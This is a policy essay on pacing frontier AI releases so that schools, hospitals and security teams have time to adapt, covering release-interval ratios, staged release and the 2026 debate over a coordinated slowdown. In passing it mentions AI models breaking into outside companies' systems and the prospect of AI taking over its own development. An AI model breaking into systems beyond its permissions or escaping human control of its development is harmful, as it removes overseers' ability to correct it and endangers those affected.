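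Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks people exaggerate the pressure to race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. For example, biologists organised a moratorium on some early genetic engineering experiments, and no country has seriously pursued human cloning, although this didn't require a treaty. Grace also objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless.

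Her examples show that restraint is possible, but the pressure against it is stronger in AI. Few people want to buy a clone, while roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios. Amodei himself wrote in an earlier essay that slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue developing it.

### Benefits that come late

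Delay can also lead to deaths. In one of Grace's own examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants developers to slow down, and expects progress to seem fast even if they do.

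The harm from delaying a release depends on what institutions would have done in the meantime. A school that plans its lessons every July loses nothing if a model is released in October instead of August, because the model misses that year's plans either way. But if a hospital can't start a three-year approval process until the model is out, each month of delay means it benefits a month later. Pacing does the least harm where institutions are still busy with the last model, which is the situation Nardo describes.

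### Slow uptake as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions already slow AI down enough. In a 2025 guide to their argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's benefits and harms come when people use it, so the speed of development matters less than it seems. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades for this reason.

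Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

American teachers only partly fit this picture. More than half were using AI at least occasionally by spring 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, a far faster uptake than that of calculators in lessons. But their lessons have changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

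Unfortunately, slow institutional change delays the benefits of chatbots more than the harms. A teacher needs time and training to build a good lesson around a chatbot, but a pupil can copy an answer without either. The students in Rismanchian's records seem to have started copying without waiting for their schools to reorganise.

A company can also speed up adoption by changing a default. When GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to think at length, use of thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success in product design, but it also means that users' slowness to adopt new capabilities may not last.

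Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people got internet access gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, and learned along the way, whereas new AI abilities reach everyone immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They also say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress, though the company based this on models it expected to build. Faster AI development doesn't make schools or hospitals adapt any faster, so it widens the gap that pacing is meant to close.

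### How many models pass before an institution settles

A simple ratio shows the size of this gap:

model generations passed = time needed to adapt ÷ time between major releases

The time between OpenAI's releases depends on whether you count smaller upgrades. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, 13 months apart. Among the smaller upgrades, GPT-5.6 went to its first users in June 2026, GPT-6 Astra came out in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two and a half months apart on average.

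| Task | Time needed | New whole-number versions | New versions including upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school rule that lasts | 5–10 years | 5–9 | 24–48 |
| Dependable evidence on a few months' use | 5–10 years | 5–9 | 24–48 |
| First results from one trial (the Turkish trial of GPT-4) | 16 months | 1.2 | 6 |
| Fix for a known software flaw | 87 days | 0.2 | 1 |

If OpenAI keeps up its recent pace, it will release at least five whole-number versions while schools settle on a rule. Companies fix security flaws much faster than that, but their security teams have to deal with every developer's models. In November 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose safety documentation Zinner dates to 9 November. At three models a month, eight or nine would come out before a typical company had fixed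 one flaw.

Some of the work can still be useful when the ratio is high. New York City's first block named ChatGPT, so it didn't cover the chatbots that followed. A rule that pupils must draft their essays in class would still apply however many new models came out. Schools can therefore avoid some of the waste by writing rules that don't depend on what the current model can do.

A staged release that delays every model by three months doesn't change the ratio, because the time between releases stays the same. Pacing lowers the ratio by lengthening that time. If OpenAI left 26 months between whole-number versions instead of 13, schools would see two to five of them before settling on a rule. To get down to one, OpenAI would have to wait five to ten years between versions, as Nardo's argument implies.

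### What extra time could cover

Most new AI abilities probably take six months to two years to become cheap and widely available, and hacking abilities take about six months or less. Institutions can do some of the work of adapting in that time.

| Task | Time needed | Could it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing regulators | Weeks | Yes |
| Fixing a known software flaw | About 3 months at the median | Yes, for a typical company |
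| Changing one year's exams and assignments | Up to 12 months | Yes, if the timing suits the school year |
| Passing a modest state law and bringing it into force | About 12 months | Sometimes, with a draft ready |
| Getting first results from a classroom trial | 16–20 months | Barely |
| Gathering dependable evidence | 5–10 years | No |
| Reorganising lessons around new curricula | 10–20 years | No |

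Staged release is most useful for software security. Google gave defenders a 13-day head start, which was too short for most companies to install a fix. A three-month delay would leave time for much of that work and still end before downloadable models caught up.

For exams, releasing at the right time of year matters more than a long delay. The College Board gave about three months' notice of its 2025 rule on SAT calculators, which suggests that schools can absorb a single clear change in that time. A chatbot upgrade released in March may disrupt coursework already under way, while a July release gives teachers the summer to revise the next year's assignments. No date suits every country, however, because Australian schools start their year when American schools are halfway through theirs.

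Briefing regulators is the easiest task, because a developer can do it without delaying anything. With such a briefing, the White House might have responded sooner to the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026.

Delaying a release by months makes little difference to work on new curricula, which takes 10 to 20 years. Staging a release could improve the evidence on how a tool affects learning, though it can't settle the question. If a developer gave a new tool first to schools chosen by lottery, researchers could compare them with schools still waiting. The developer would have to keep the tool from the other pupils long enough to test what the first group had learned, probably at least a term.

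### The debate over pacing in 2026

In 2026 developers began asking for a slower pace, mostly to give safety researchers time and only secondarily to help institutions adapt. In June Anthropic proposed a way for leading companies to slow down or pause together, which would allow more time for safety research and institutional adaptation, according to a summary by Fudan University. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into outside companies' systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden". That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

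In a letter dated 4 September, some legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace laws.

On 12 September Amodei urged companies to slow down and let independent evaluators work inside them. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, but two days later President Trump called the idea's premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump had already said that pacing would give China an advantage. The accord he signed with AI companies at the end of the month called for monitoring and audits, but not a slower pace.

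The agreement between rivals also led to a lawsuit. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman had replied that companies did not need to wait for one.

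The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking the government for regulation. On their theory, Google could delay a model for the sake of defenders, and a state could require every developer to give schools notice. An agreement between rivals to hold all major releases until the summer holidays would be riskier, even if schools had asked for it. The case had only just begun, so nobody knows whether a court will accept this theory. But the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to discourage companies from coordinating in the ways that would give institutions the most time.

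Others question whether the industry should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed that laws govern the pace instead. His five principles include independent testing and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem but be subject to the same delays as other AI laws.

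None of the detailed proposals ties the pace to how well institutions are coping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would cross a limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A company could reach that milestone even if schools and hospitals had changed nothing.

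In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share of their computing used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They want governments to use that year to work on a more lasting policy, because they don't think the delay alone would prevent AI from taking over. A year would also be long enough for one round of exams or a modest state law, if someone were responsible for using it that way.

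### Making better use of the time

Slowing AI and adapting to it are different kinds of policy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "capability-modifying" for measures that change which AI systems exist or who can get them, such as safeguards and staged release. Adaptation measures take the AI as given and change the rest of society. Climate policy similarly divides into cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

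Like Toner, Bernardi and colleagues expect capability-modifying measures to become less effective as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Such measures also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses might stop a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

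They sort adaptation measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. Measures against copied homework can be sorted the same way.

| Type of measure | AI-written scam emails | Copied homework |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make the harmful use harder or less attractive | Make staff contact details harder to find | Stop counting homework towards grades |
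| Defence: make the use less likely to do harm | Train staff to recognise the emails | Ask pupils to explain their answers in class |
| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Put false documents on the company's servers | Use supervised tests to find and help pupils who have fallen behind |

A school can take all three measures for homework without knowing which model its pupils use. It also doesn't need the developer's permission.

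Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess the risks, choose among possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work, which starts the cycle again. Early information speeds up the first step. The third is often the slowest, and they note that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. Institutions would therefore waste the time gained by pacing if they spent all of it waiting for more information about AI instead of acting.

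For a school, one cycle could fit into a year. In March a developer would publish a list of the kinds of homework its next model could do. Teachers would choose new assignments by June, start using them in the autumn and check the results with a supervised test in January. They could then revise the assignments before the next model arrived. This works with one major release a year, but not with an upgrade every two and a half months. It also depends on advance notice, which burdens a developer less than a delay would.

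Developers could also offer schools stable versions, much as Texas Instruments kept its graphing calculators nearly the same for years. If the school version of a chatbot changed only every three years, a school that needed 5 to 10 years to settle its rules would have to adapt to two or three versions instead of five to nine. Developers would still have to fix security flaws and serious errors, but could do so without changing the model's abilities.

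A stable version would help most in lessons and supervised exams, where the school controls the device. It would not solve the homework problem, because pupils can open a newer chatbot at home. Teachers and exam boards would benefit as they did from the unchanging calculator, and research would stay relevant for longer. If the version had been fixed for three years, schools would still have been using GPT-4 when the first results of the Turkish trial appeared.
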